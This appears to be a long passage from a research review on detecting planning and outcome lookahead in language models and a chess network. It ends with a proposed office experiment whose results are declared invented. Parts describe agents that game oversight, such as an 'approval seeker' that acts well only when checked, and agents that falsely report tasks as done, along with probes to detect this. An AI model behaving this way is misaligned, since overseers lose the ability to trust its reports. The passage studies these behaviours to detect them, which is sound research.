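In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) developed a method for detecting planning without assuming in advance which later word a model is planning or how far away it is. They first find the features that help produce the next token, then keep those that also directly promote some later token. They count one of these features as planning if suppressing it removes the later token from the output and changes both the next token and at least one token in between. They excluded cases in which the later token was already in the prompt or the suppression produced nonsense.

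They applied the method to Gemma-2-2B, which has about two billion parameters. Given the carrot line, the model wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit", but none of its features met the criteria. Features for "habit" affected the output only at the last word, so the model apparently improvised, whereas Claude 3.5 Haiku had planned ahead for the same couplet.

The researchers then tested 60 short programming tasks that the instruction-tuned version of the model could solve. They found planning in 13 and improvisation in 11, and could not classify the other 36. In one planned case, the program had to form the largest possible number from a list of digits. A feature for "sort" was already active when the model began the line that sorts the list. When the researchers suppressed it, the model started a different program that never sorted the digits and failed the tests.

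The version without instruction tuning solved all 11 improvised tasks but only 7 of the 13 planned ones. It did plan, but sometimes towards the wrong token. In a task that needed the formula n(n + 1)(n + 2)/6, it had features for both the correct "2" and an incorrect minus sign, and suppressing the minus-sign feature led it to the correct formula. Post-training may therefore improve the choice between plans, but with so few tasks, the planned ones may have just been harder.

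Hanna and Ameisen suggest that pre-training might do little to encourage planning because the training text supplies "an" even when the model fails to predict it, so the model never has to continue from its own mistake. Reward training on a model's own output does not provide this correction.

### Same words, different effects

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) treats the rhyme result as evidence against the view that a next-token predictor can look only one token ahead. Evidence that an agent prepares for later words does not by itself count against the view that its target is predicting text, because planning a rhyme helps predict poems and planning a call to "sort" helps predict programs.

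In all these experiments, the planned item is part of the model's own output. A text-directed system could represent "rabbit" in advance because couplets usually rhyme, and a world-directed system could do so because its goal is to produce a rhyming poem. A poem cannot separate these explanations because its wording is also the result, but code can, because the same words can have different effects.

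In the digit task, the model might represent "sort" as a word that usually appears in such programs, or it might represent the ordered list that the call produces. An experimenter could distinguish these by changing the documentation in the prompt that defines what each command does. One version would keep the name "sort" but define it as shuffling the list. Another would keep the command that puts the list in order but give it a meaningless name, "tiv". A synonym such as "arrange" would be a poor choice of name, because its activations probably overlap with those for "sort".

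| Command the model is about to write | Effect on the list | Representation of the word "sort" | Representation of an ordered list |
|---|---|---|---|
| sort | Puts it in order | Active | Active |
| sort | Shuffles it | Active | Inactive |
| tiv | Puts it in order | Inactive | Active |

Ordinary programming tasks provide only the first row, in which the representations of the word "sort" and of the ordered list would both be active. To make the test causal, the experimenter could amplify the representation being tested in a version where "sort" shuffles the list and "tiv" puts it in order. This should make the model more likely to write "sort" if the representation is of the word, and "tiv" if it is of the ordered list.

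None of the rhyme or code experiments includes this contrast. Finding that a model represents the current list would also not be enough. *Before the Choice* makes this point about a model trained on the board game Othello, where representing the current board is different from representing the boards that would follow from moves the model does not choose. Researchers have looked for that kind of lookahead mainly in networks that play chess or move through grid worlds.

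## Experiments on lookahead to later states of an environment

An agent has outcome lookahead if it represents the state an action would lead to and this representation affects whether it chooses the action. Outcome lookahead is harder to detect than a planned rhyme because a researcher can check the rhyme when it appears in the output, but the state a rejected action would have led to never occurs.

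### Four conditions for outcome lookahead

Strong evidence of outcome lookahead would meet four conditions, which the waterworks panel can illustrate:

1. *Alternatives*: researchers can read out the predicted state for actions that the agent considers but doesn't take. Before the agent presses ON to stop the pump on the crossed panel, its activations should also show that OFF would leave the water running.
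2. *Rules*: the predicted state follows the rules in force, even when they are reversed. The prediction for ON should be a stopped pump on the crossed panel and a running pump on the normal one.
3. *Influence*: altering the prediction changes the choice in the direction the goal requires. If researchers change the prediction for ON from a stopped pump to a running one, an agent that has to stop the pump should become less likely to press ON.
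4. *Goal*: the effect survives rewording but reverses when the goal is reversed. The same alteration should still discourage ON if the ticket says "halt the flow", but encourage it if the ticket asks for the water to keep running.

Each condition rules out a simpler explanation. The alternatives condition rules out the possibility that the agent represents only what usually follows the action it is about to take, as a model writing a couplet represents the coming rhyme. The rules condition rules out the possibility that it merely associates OFF with stopping. The influence condition rules out a correct prediction that the agent never uses, and the goal condition rules out an alteration that only makes one button's name more likely.

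### A chess network that represents later moves

*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies the neural network that suggests moves in Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess engine. The full engine searches through many possible continuations, but the network alone takes one position and assigns a probability to every legal move without searching. The network still reaches a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess.

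Jenner and colleagues selected about 22,500 puzzles with a single winning move that Leela finds and a weaker version of Leela misses. In one puzzle, White gives up a knight on the square g6, Black's pawn takes it, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. They count these as the first, second and third moves. Leela outputs only the first, and it receives a new position before it has to choose again. A representation of the third move can therefore only help Leela choose the first move or estimate who is winning, which is the network's other output. In the couplet, by contrast, the representation of "rabbit" was preparation for writing that word.

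Leela keeps separate activations for each of the 64 squares, so the researchers could test squares one at a time. They made a small change to each position, such as adding a piece, that strongly affected Leela's choice but barely affected the weaker network's. They then copied the activations for one square from the changed position into the original one. When they did this in layer 10 for the square where the third move lands, the log-odds of the winning move fell by 1.88 on average, which would lower a probability of 50% to 13%. Excluding that square, the first move's landing square and the square they had changed, copying the activations for the most influential square in each puzzle lowered the log-odds by 0.55 on average.

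Two more interventions traced how this information moves through the network. One attention head in layer 12 often carries information from the third move's landing square back to the first move's. Setting that link to zero, one of about 1.5 million in the network, lowered the log-odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles. Other heads link squares according to how a particular piece moves. A "rook head", for example, links squares a rook can move between. In puzzles that continue beyond the third move, the researchers stopped the heads for the relevant piece from carrying information away from the square where that piece would land. This lowered the log-odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of these puzzles. This intervention comes closest to testing for a later state and not just a later move, because it blocks information about what the piece would do from its new square.

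A probe also predicted the third move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for the same method on a network with random weights.

These results partly meet the influence condition, because removing information about the continuation makes the move that depends on it less likely. A stronger test would insert a different continuation and check whether Leela switches to the move that fits it. The results do not meet the alternatives condition, because Jenner and colleagues followed only one line of play per puzzle, always starting with the move Leela chose, and did not test whether Leela compares several lines. The rules of chess and the aim of winning also stayed fixed. Leela has no input for telling it to lose, so testing the goal condition would require retraining it.

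The puzzles were also unusual in that the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move in 83% of them, often to capture a sacrificed piece. The effects were weaker in the other puzzles, so Leela may rely on lookahead less in ordinary positions.

### A winning move that the network finds but does not play

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, examined puzzles that the same network gets wrong. They converted the activations after each layer into move probabilities, as if the remaining layers had contributed nothing. In many puzzles, the winning move ranked first in a middle layer but not in the final output.

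The researchers called these "forgotten puzzles" and collected 8,648 of them, compared with 23,601 puzzles that Leela solved under the same selection criteria. They kept a forgotten puzzle only if Leela also gave a probability above 50% to each of the winning side's later moves once the earlier ones had been played.

In 87.3% of the forgotten puzzles, the winning line gives up material. The winning move is usually a check or a capture, but in 68.3% of cases Leela replaces it with a quiet move. Sandmann and colleagues suspected that safe play had generally been right in Leela's training games. If so, each forgotten puzzle is a divergence task in which the quiet move is the usual action and the sacrifice is the effective one.

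To test whether Leela missed these sacrifices because its lookahead failed, Sandmann and colleagues repeated the tests that Jenner and colleagues had used. Even though Leela was about to play a different move, a probe could read out the third move of the winning line with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles. Cutting the link in layer 12 again lowered the log-odds of the winning move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles. In one puzzle, the move's probability fell from 5.8% to 1.0%. The network had therefore computed at least part of the winning continuation, which made the winning move more likely, but not likely enough for Leela to choose it.

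In 63.4% of the forgotten puzzles, the winning move still ranked first after the last step in which squares exchange information. Only one processing step remained in the main network, so that step must have displaced the winning move in most cases.

Leela's other output estimates the winning chances. When Sandmann and colleagues gave the network the position after each of the two moves, this estimate was higher after the winning sacrifice in 97.0% of the puzzles. The result resembles that of the bandit task, in which a language model named the right option in its reasoning but did not reliably choose it.

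To find out what displaces the winning move, the researchers measured which features of a position each layer's preferred moves would improve, using formulas from an older version of the chess program Stockfish that score features such as king safety. Leela's early and middle layers favour attack, while its late layers increasingly favour safety. The researchers then altered the activations in layer 13 so that Leela put less weight on the opponent's threats. With this change, Leela solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. In a general set of 10,000 puzzles, it solved 519 that it had failed before and failed 129 that it had solved before. Random changes helped much less.

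The steering result of 71.7% is weaker evidence for the explanation than it first appears. The same change also solved 34.4% of the puzzles in which the winning move had never ranked first in any layer, so it must do more than recover solutions the network had already found. Most of the winning moves are forcing, so steering Leela towards attacking moves in general would help whether or not it had looked ahead. The claim that a preference for safety overrides lookahead depends on the probes and the severed link as well as on this result.

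Leela's training would have rewarded the sacrifice in the forgotten puzzles if those positions had come up. The network learned to match the moves favoured by a search, and when Sandmann and colleagues ran that search on the puzzles, it gave the winning move 93.1% of its weight on average. The preference for quiet, safe moves is therefore more likely to be a general tendency that works in most games and carries over to positions where it fails than something training taught for these positions. The late layers improve play overall, since the network's rating in an internal tournament rose from 1670 at the next-to-last layer to 2268 at the output.

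A test that recorded only Leela's moves would count a forgotten puzzle as a failure, and an experimenter might conclude that the network had not evaluated the sacrifice's consequences. An experimenter who looked only at its activations could make the opposite mistake and predict that it would play the sacrifice. The log-odds of the sacrifice seem to combine evidence from lookahead with a bias toward typical moves, much like the log-odds of the predictors that keep giving weight to typicality.

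The forgotten puzzles also partly meet the alternatives condition, because the probe reads out the continuation of a move that Leela doesn't play. To meet the condition fully, researchers would also have to read out what follows the quiet move. Otherwise, they can't tell whether Leela compares the two outcomes.

### Maps and plans in a language-model agent

Unlike a chess network, which chooses a move in one pass, a language-model agent can write hundreds of words before it acts. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for internal maps and plans in GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI. The model received a grid drawn in text symbols, showing walls, its position and a goal, and chose one of four moves at each step.

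The model's behaviour in the grids already gave some evidence about its aims. Rotating or reflecting the grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference to its performance, but adding a useless object did affect it. When the researchers added a key to a grid with no door, the model picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards it. They suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. Fetching the key would then be a usual action that had no benefit in this grid.

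The researchers then trained a probe to reconstruct the grid from the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model began to reason. The probe identified about 70% of the cells correctly and placed the agent and the goal, on average, less than two steps from their true positions, even on 15 by 15 grids. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the reconstructed one, which suggests that the model often chose sensible moves based on an inaccurate internal map. Some of these matches were probably chance, since two of the four moves often lead closer to the goal. The real grid also usually predicted the model's moves better than the reconstructed one.

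Another probe predicted the next ten moves at once. It got the first move right 41.5% of the time from activations before the reasoning and 66.5% from those after it. It was less accurate on longer sequences. At best, it got all of the first five moves right in 7.3% of cases, using activations from before the reasoning. Random guessing would achieve about 0.1%, but this is a weak baseline because a path often continues in one direction for several steps.

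One probe recovers the current grid and the other recovers a plan, so neither tests for a predicted state. The plan is a list of the agent's own later outputs, which makes it more like a planned rhyme. To meet the alternatives condition, a probe would have to show where the agent would end up after a move it rejects.

Arghal and colleagues also copied activations between pairs of grids that differed in the position of the agent or the goal, and therefore in the correct move. Replacing the activations in a single layer never changed the model's move in 456 attempts, but replacing them in every layer always did. The second result is weak evidence of influence, because replacing every layer's activations for the grid is almost the same as giving the model the other grid, and replacing them just before the answer may copy a decision the model has already made.

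### The gap between belief and action

Okcu and colleagues studied the same model in a grid where it had to collect a key to open a locked door. They analysed 3,194 decisions and gave the difference between what an agent knows and what it does a numerical definition, the *belief-action gap*. Probes first estimate how likely the agent thinks it is to be in each possible state *s*. A second model then estimates from the agent's choices how much it values each state, written g. If the agent chooses action *a*, the gap is

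gap = highest average of g(next state after a′) over all actions a′ − average of g(next state after a)

where both averages run over the states the agent might be in. In the paper's constructed example, moving up has an average value of 3.95 and the agent moves right, which has an average value of 2.47. The gap is therefore 1.48.

GPT-OSS-20B's actions were more consistent with its estimated beliefs and values after reasoning than when it was made to answer without reasoning. The average gap fell from 0.467 to 0.268. However, a probe's accuracy in identifying the agent's exact position also fell, from 34.8% to 13.1%.

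A small gap does not by itself show that the model looked ahead to outcomes, even though the formula contains the next state, because Okcu and colleagues worked out the next states from the true rules of the game, not from the model's activations. They also fitted the values to the model's own choices, separately before and after reasoning, so the two gaps may not be on quite the same scale. The fit was loose, since the fitted values predicted only 45.2% of new choices after reasoning, compared with 25% for guessing. The change in the gap is therefore better evidence about how consistent the choices were than about how the model made them.

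In other tests, the researchers stopped the model partway through its reasoning and made it answer immediately. They first altered either the text it had written or its activations:

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Add a sentence calling the second-choice move correct, when the model gives its eventual move a probability below 70% | Switches to the named move in 100% of cases |
| Add the same sentence, when that probability is at least 95% | Switches to the named move in 62.5% |
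| Add a neutral sentence | Changes its move in 9.6% |
| Steer the activations towards a chosen move | Switches to that move in 3.6%, the same as with random steering |
| Replace the activations for the last 12 tokens of reasoning with those from another decision | Switches to the other decision's move in 20.8% |

The written reasoning clearly affects the choice. But the added sentence names a move, not an outcome. This makes the named move the plausible answer, so a text-directed system would switch too. Adding a false claim about a consequence, such as "moving right leads into a wall", would be more informative. An agent that chooses moves for their results should then avoid moving right when its goal is to make progress.

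Okcu and colleagues wrote questions about what each possible move would lead to, including the square where the agent would land, but the accuracy figures they report are for questions about the current state. The model's preferred move changed in 682 cases, and its answers to those questions changed between right and wrong in only 14 of them. Most changes in preferred move therefore did not come from correcting an error about the current state. They could have come from predictions about the next state, but the reported answers cannot show whether they did.

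### World models in fine-tuned planners

Another way to look for a world model is to check whether a language model can tell which actions are possible. In *A Close Look At World Model Recovery in Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners*, Emami, Qiang and Graf (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2 to write complete plans for Blocksworld and for a simple delivery problem. The trained models reached the goal in about 99% of new problems of the same size.

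The researchers stopped each plan at a random point and added every possible next action, whether the rules allowed it or not. Probes trained on the activations at the added action distinguished allowed actions from forbidden ones almost perfectly. Other probes predicted facts about the state that the action would produce. In Blocksworld, these probes could predict whether the robot hand would be empty, but they could not accurately predict which block would be on top of which.

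This design covers actions that the model would not have chosen, so it comes closer to the alternatives condition than the grid-world probes do. But the action was already in the text when the researchers read the activations, so a model that only keeps track of what the text describes would also represent the result. Outcome lookahead requires the prediction to exist before the choice. Emami and colleagues also did not alter the activations to test whether the model used them, and they kept the rules of each problem fixed.

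The content of the training plans made a large difference to the models' output. The researchers checked how often a model gave every allowed action a higher probability than every forbidden one, and also tested the Blocksworld models on problems with more blocks than they had trained on:

| Blocksworld training plans | Ranked every allowed action above every forbidden one | Reached the goal with six blocks |
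|---|---|---|
| Random allowed actions | 80% | 0% |
| Random allowed actions that never return to an earlier state | 36% | 53% |
| Plans from a conventional planner | 9% | 59% |

Emami and colleagues infer from the low rankings and near-perfect probes that the models encode more than their output shows. For the model trained on a planner's output, there is a simpler explanation. A model that writes good plans should give almost no probability to an action that is allowed but useless, just as it does to a forbidden one. The model with the best ranking also never reached the goal with six blocks, so representing which actions are possible is evidently not enough to choose the ones that lead to the goal.

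### Whether learning to predict outcomes improves action

If agents choose actions by predicting their outcomes, making those predictions worse should also make their actions worse. *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?* tests this by training a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, in three ways and comparing how each version performs on household tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based environment. In all three, the model received an observation and an action and had to predict the next observation. The first version earned a reward when its prediction resembled the actual next observation, and the second when its prediction resembled a real observation from an unrelated moment. The third was rewarded by coin toss. The untrained model served as a comparison.

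| Training | Correct predictions | Success per attempt | Tasks solved at least once in 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8% | 11.5% | 56.2% |
| True outcomes | 57.0% | 37.3% | 83.9% |
| Mismatched outcomes | 27.3% | 34.6% | 83.2% |
| Coin tosses | 52.8% | 30.4% | 87.2% |

Training on mismatched outcomes made the model's predictions much worse, yet its success rate tripled, almost matching that of the model trained on true outcomes. The prompt in these tests listed the available actions. Without the list, the model trained on mismatched outcomes succeeded more often than the one trained on true outcomes (14.5% versus 9.0%). In ScienceWorld, another text environment, the predictions also changed far more than the success rates, although no model succeeded often there.

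Much of the improvement seems to have come from more basic changes. With the list available, the untrained model failed to carry out any action in 63% of steps, and all three kinds of training cut this to between 14% and 20%. The trained models also spent less time repeating the same actions. True outcomes still gave the highest success rate per attempt when the model had the list, so accurate predictions may have helped a little.

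A model's actions don't always follow from its predictions. In one run, the model trained on mismatched outcomes had to heat an apple. It wrote that the open microwave wouldn't heat the apple and considered the stove instead. It then used the microwave anyway, "just in case", and this worked.

The results are evidence that this model's actions depend little on the predictions it gives when asked. They don't rule out outcome lookahead, because the model may make different predictions while it is acting. The effect may also vary with the task. The paper cites a Rubik's cube study in which training a model to predict the cube's true state made that state easier to read from its activations. Models with more readable states then improved more with later reward training.

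### What a probe may be reading

In their work on MCAIR, Xu, Song and colleagues put probes to a more practical use by training them to detect false success. If the activations show that the work is unfinished while the agent writes that it is done, the false report is unlikely to come from ignorance.

However, such a probe might detect signs of failure without detecting any representation of the unfinished state. A classifier that used only words and pairs of words already did well at finding false successes in customer-service runs, so the text alone contains many clues. A probe therefore needs to outperform a text classifier on the same runs. It should also be tested on pairs of runs that end with the same message but in which only one agent has finished the work. Even then, the probe would detect only that the task is currently unfinished, which falls short of predicting what another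 action would do.

Okcu and colleagues used a probe to estimate from a model's activations how settled the model's decision was. The estimates had a rank correlation of 0.77 with the measured values, where 1 would be perfect agreement. A baseline that used only the length of the reasoning reached 0.64, so most of the probe's apparent success could have come from this superficial feature.

These problems would be worse with a web agent. Suppose researchers train a probe to test whether the agent predicts that clicking a button will cancel an order. Cancellation pages often share a layout, with a red button and a warning, so the probe could learn to recognise the layout instead. The researchers could check for this by changing what the documentation says the button does while keeping the page the same, and by redesigning the page while keeping the button's function. If the probe detects the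 predicted outcome, its output should change with the documentation but not with the design.

Interventions would be difficult too. Copying activations between two runs works best when the prompts match except for one fact, as the paired grids did. On a live site, prices and messages change between visits, and one different click leads to different pages from then on. The copied activations would carry all these differences, so researchers could not tell which one had changed the agent's behaviour. They could avoid this by saving a copy of the site and restoring it before each run. They would still have to find where the agent keeps its prediction, which may be spread over many layers or written out in its reasoning.

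## A combined experiment and how to read its results

A simulated office is easier to study than a live website because every run can start from the same saved state. It also lets a single experiment vary the rules, the goal and the checking of reports. The experiment described here is a proposal, and all of its results are invented.

### The office

An agent receives a ticket about a contract waiting in an outbox. It can run one command on the file, either `send` or `archive`, and then has to write a report. Commands take effect overnight, so the agent writes its report before anyone knows the result. The experiment varies three things:

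- *Effect*: In a normal office, `send` delivers the contract to the client and `archive` stores it. In a swapped office, `send` stores it and `archive` delivers it. In both offices, the network confuses the two commands 20% of the time, so the right command succeeds in 80% of runs and the wrong one in 20%.
- *Goal*: The ticket asks the agent either to get the contract to the client or to clear it from the outbox without the client receiving it.
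- *Check*: In checked runs, the prompt explains that a supervisor will look in the client's inbox the next day and approve the ticket only if the goal has been met. In unchecked runs, the software approves the ticket as soon as the agent writes "done", and the prompt asks for care in a sentence of similar length.

Combining these gives eight conditions. The network has to be unreliable because a success-conditioned predictor and a goal pursuer behave the same way when outcomes are certain. Changing the effect and the goal separately applies both criteria from animal learning.

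The swapped commands have a precedent in *The Larger They Are, the Harder They Fail* (2023), which swapped the names of Python functions. In one example, the code swapped `any` and `all`, and GPT-3.5 still used both with their ordinary meanings, even though the prompt contained two correct examples of swapped functions. The overall design can follow *Instrumental Choices* (2026), which varies factors such as permission and stakes separately in matched versions of a task and classifies the results by fixed rules.

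The analysis should record each choice by its effect as well as its name. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (Pona, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a game in which option 2 means hiding from a bear in one scene and facing a lion in another. Similarly, an agent that runs `send` in both offices does two different things with the same command.

### Making sure the agent knows the rules

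Every prompt includes a log of ten earlier commands and their results. Half the prompts also state the true rules, to help rule out poor rule learning as the cause of errors. *Test-Time Adaptation for LLM Agents via Environment Interaction* (2025) found that information about how an environment works is critical in complex settings where a model's existing knowledge fails. Similarly, *When Local Definitions Are Missing* (2026) found that a model misread a contract containing redefined words when it lacked the definition, but answered correctly when given it.

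However, stating the rules also changes which command is typical, as the note taped to the crossed panel did. In *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following* (2026), telling a model that "letter" means "mouse" raised the probability of "letter" as the next word after "The cat chased the tiny gray" from 0% to 59%. The experimenter should therefore use the model from before post-training to measure how typical each command is under each prompt.

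In runs without stated rules, it is fair to compare the agent with an ideal reader of the same log. *STOCKTAKE* (2026) uses this kind of benchmark for business simulations, because a comparison with a program that knows the hidden facts wouldn't show whether an agent didn't know those facts or knew them and failed to act. Suppose eight of the ten logged results fit the swapped rules and two fit the normal ones. Each result that fits the swapped rules multiplies the odds of a swap by 0.8 ÷ 0.2 = 4, and each that fits the normal rules divides them by 4, so the ten results together multiply the odds by 4⁶ = 4,096. A reader who initially thought that one office in a hundred was swapped should now be about 98% sure that this one is.

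A separate test asks the agent to predict where the contract will be after each command. It has to run in a fresh session, because `archive` would be a plausible next step for an agent that had just written "`archive` will deliver the contract". *From Knowing to Acting* (2026) similarly scored knowledge and action separately. For tasks that required a tool, it took the share of cases in which a model judged correctly but acted wrongly, and subtracted the share in which it acted correctly without the right judgement. The difference was 42.58 percentage points for one version of the model Qwen3-235B and 1.96 for the version that reasons first. A wrong command in the office is therefore more informative if the agent has had a chance to reason.

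### What four systems would do

Suppose the usual command is `send` for a delivery ticket and `archive` for a non-delivery ticket, and each has a 90% probability of coming next in the relevant prompts, even after the log. The *plain predictor* follows these probabilities. The *predictor of a successful author* multiplies each command's probability by its chance of meeting the goal, as a success-conditioned predictor does. The *approval seeker* chooses the command most likely to get the ticket approved, and uses the usual one when any command would be approved. The *state pursuer* tries to put the contract where the ticket specifies. The approval seeker and the state pursuer each make a mistake in about 3% of the runs in which they try to find the effective command.

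The table shows how often each system would choose the effective command in runs without stated rules. For simplicity, the predictions treat the rules as known and are the same for both goals.

| System | Normal, checked | Normal, unchecked | Swapped, checked | Swapped, unchecked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain predictor | 90% | 90% | 10% | 10% |
| Predictor of a successful author | 97% | 97% | 31% | 31% |
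| Approval seeker | 97% | 90% | 97% | 10% |
| State pursuer | 97% | 97% | 97% | 97% |

The normal office barely distinguishes the four systems. In the swapped office, the predictor of a successful author gives the effective command a weight of 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 and the usual command a weight of 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18. It therefore chooses the effective command 31% of the time, since 0.08 ÷ (0.08 + 0.18) ≈ 0.31.

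Each pair of systems has a comparison that separates it, always in the swapped office:

| Pair | Comparison | Predicted rate of effective commands |
|---|---|---|
| Plain predictor and predictor of a successful author | Either checking condition | 10% and 31% |
| Plain predictor and approval seeker | Checked runs | 10% and 97% |
| Plain predictor and state pursuer | Either checking condition | 10% and 97% |
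| Predictor of a successful author and approval seeker | Remove the check | Stays at 31%; falls from 97% to 10% |
| Predictor of a successful author and state pursuer | Raise the usual command's probability from 90% to 99% | Falls from 31% to 4%; stays at 97% |
| Approval seeker and state pursuer | Unchecked runs | 10% and 97% |

The predictor of a successful author and the state pursuer already differ in the swapped office, at 31% and 97%. A more reliable network would narrow that gap, but changing typicality would still separate them.

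The approval seeker is the hardest to identify. Without a check, it has no reason to avoid the effective command and might choose it if the prompt states the rules. The contrast should be clearer when the agent has to work out the rules from the log, because an agent can get approval without that effort.

The non-delivery tickets reveal agents that respond to the swap but not to the goal. An agent that always chose the command most likely to deliver the contract would look like a state pursuer on delivery tickets, where 97% of its commands would be effective, but only 3% would be effective on non-delivery tickets.

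### Estimating the two weights

Real agents may mix these strategies. An experimenter can estimate how much typicality and predicted success each contribute by fitting a logistic regression, which models the log-odds of a choice as a weighted sum:

log-odds of `archive` = c + w × T + v × D

Here T is the log ratio of how typical `archive` is to how typical `send` is, and D is the log ratio of `archive`'s chance of meeting the goal to `send`'s. The constant c captures a fixed preference for one of the names, and w and v are the weights on typicality and predicted success. The plain predictor has w = 1 and v = 0, and the predictor of a successful author has w = 1 and v = 1. The state pursuer has w = 0 and, with the error rate assumed above, v = 2.5. The approval seeker has the state pursuer's weights when someone checks and the plain predictor's when nobody does, so the regression should estimate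 separate weights for the two conditions.

*From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents* (2026) similarly fitted a logistic regression for each model to attribute its wins and losses to features of a game. Estimating w and v separately requires typicality and success to vary independently. For example, renaming `send` to `deliver_to_client` would probably make the usual command more typical, while changing the network's error rate changes only the chances of success.

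Suppose an agent with a delivery ticket in the swapped office produces these results:

| Condition | T | D | Runs `archive` | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original names, 20% network errors | −2.20 | 1.39 | 87% | 1.90 |
| `archive` less typical (1% instead of 10%) | −4.60 | 1.39 | 72% | 0.94 |
| Original names, 40% network errors | −2.20 | 0.41 | 48% | −0.08 |

Making `archive` less typical lowers T by 2.40 and the log-odds by 0.96, so w = 0.96 ÷ 2.40 = 0.4. More network errors lower D by 0.98 and the log-odds by 1.98, so v is about 2. This agent's choices depend strongly on predicted success, but typicality still has two-fifths of the weight it has for a plain predictor.

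A reward-trained policy that follows the theoretical formula would have w = 1, even if a large reward made it choose the effective command nearly every time. But this policy responds to the difference between the two commands' chances of success, while the predictor of a successful author responds to their ratio. The experimenter could test which one an agent uses by making the network lose 90% of deliveries, which would lower the commands' chances of delivery from 80% and 20% to 8% and 2%. The ratio would stay at 4 to 1, but the difference would shrink from 60 percentage points to 6.

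Errors in measuring typicality are a more serious problem, because random errors in T pull the estimate of w toward zero, making the agent appear to depend less on typicality than it does. Such errors are likely with commercial models, since outsiders usually can't query the version from before post-training. The experimenter also needs many different offices, because the results of a hundred runs of one prompt could reflect a quirk of its wording.

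Conditions in which both commands work equally well should be analyzed separately. Arghal and colleagues gave their agent a grid with two equally short paths, one with a useless key on it, and the agent picked up the key in 67.3% of runs. An agent pursuing the goal could also prefer the path with the key, since neither path is shorter. An agent that uses typicality only to break ties should have a positive w when the commands are equally good and a w near zero when one is clearly better.

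### Changing a predicted outcome inside the model

Researchers with access to the model's activations can test whether its predictions affect its choices. They would first look in both offices for a representation of where each command would put the contract, including the command the agent doesn't choose. They would then change the prediction for `archive` in the swapped office from delivery to storage and repeat the test for both goals, which covers all four conditions for outcome lookahead.

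After this change, the model represents both commands as likely to store the contract. On a delivery ticket, both now appear to have a 20% chance of success, and on a non-delivery ticket, both appear to have an 80% chance. Predicted success therefore no longer favours either command, and each system should change its use of `archive` as follows:

| System | Delivery ticket | Non-delivery ticket |
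|---|---|---|
| Plain predictor | Stays at 10% | Stays at 90% |
| Predictor of a successful author | Falls from 31% to 10% | Rises from 69% to 90% |
| Approval seeker, checked | Falls from 97% to 50% | Rises from 3% to 50% |
| Approval seeker, unchecked | Stays at 10% | Stays at 90% |
| State pursuer | Falls from 97% to 50% | Rises from 3% to 50% |

The state pursuer and the predictor of a successful author both show the reversal between the two goals, because both use predicted outcomes. When the outcomes no longer favour either command, the predictor returns to the usual one, while the state pursuer becomes indifferent unless it breaks ties by typicality. Evidence of outcome lookahead therefore rules out plain prediction but doesn't by itself establish a world-directed target.

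In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) offer a way to judge the size of the effect. They altered what three open-weight models represented about an opponent in a game, then compared the models' choices with those made when the altered belief was true. In simple two-player games, the change moved the choices in the right direction in about 70% of trials, where chance would give 50%. For the altered `archive` prediction, the equivalent comparison is an office where both commands actually do usually store the file. If the intervention works as intended, the agent should make about the same choices as it does there.

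A failed intervention would be hard to interpret, because a model can have useful information that it barely uses. Sobotka and colleagues calculated that the models would have earned more in about 95% of the simple games by acting on the beliefs read from their activations. An alteration made just before the agent names a command could also come too late to affect the choice. When Okcu and colleagues interrupted a model's reasoning to ask for its move, its preference had typically settled by about halfway through.

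### Adjusting for ability

An agent that can't work out the rules shouldn't count as indifferent to the goal. Everitt and colleagues account for this in their score by dividing the agent's gain over random action by the gain it would make if it fully used its abilities.

They tested eight models on four tasks with three to five blocks of unknown or stated height:

- *Information gathering*: measure the blocks, with random error, and build the tallest possible tower from two of them.
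- *Cognitive effort*: given the heights, divide the blocks into two towers that are as equal as possible.
- *Plan and execute*: choose such a division and build it, while 20% of actions change at random and irrelevant Wikipedia text sometimes interrupts.
- *Combined*: do the same without being told the heights.

To estimate full use in the information-gathering task, each model first measured a single block as its only task. A simulation then took the true heights of a set of blocks, added errors drawn from the model's measurements, and selected the two blocks that seemed tallest. The true height of the resulting tower was one estimate of what the model could achieve, and the final estimate was the average of 10,000 of these. The other tasks used the same approach, with errors from subtasks such as listing possible divisions and building a specified tower.

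Scores reflected how close a model's results came to what its abilities allowed, so they differed from plain success. No model did the plan-and-execute task perfectly, but Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored very highly. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were nearly perfect at building a specified tower but did no better than the others on the full task, so their scores were lower. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks.

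Two further tests checked other explanations for why most models fell short of a full score. Gemini models generally did better when guided through the subtasks in one long conversation than when left to do the whole task, so longer prompts were not the main reason. Encouraging Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers, but not to the level its abilities allowed.

In the office, the relevant subtask is predicting each command's effect. Suppose an agent identifies the effective command 90% of the time when asked. If it always acted on its answer, it would meet the goal in 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 20% = 74% of runs, while random choice would succeed in 50%. A plain predictor with this ability chooses the effective command 90% of the time in the normal office, so it also succeeds in 74% of runs and gets a perfect score of 1, although it never considers the outcome. In the swapped office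 it succeeds in 26% of runs, so its score is (26 − 50) ÷ (74 − 50) = −1.

Adjusting for ability removes one explanation for failure but doesn't show what the agent is aiming at. To show that, the score has to stay high after the swap. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) found that differences in traits such as risk aversion can matter even between equally able systems, leading to predictable differences in task performance.

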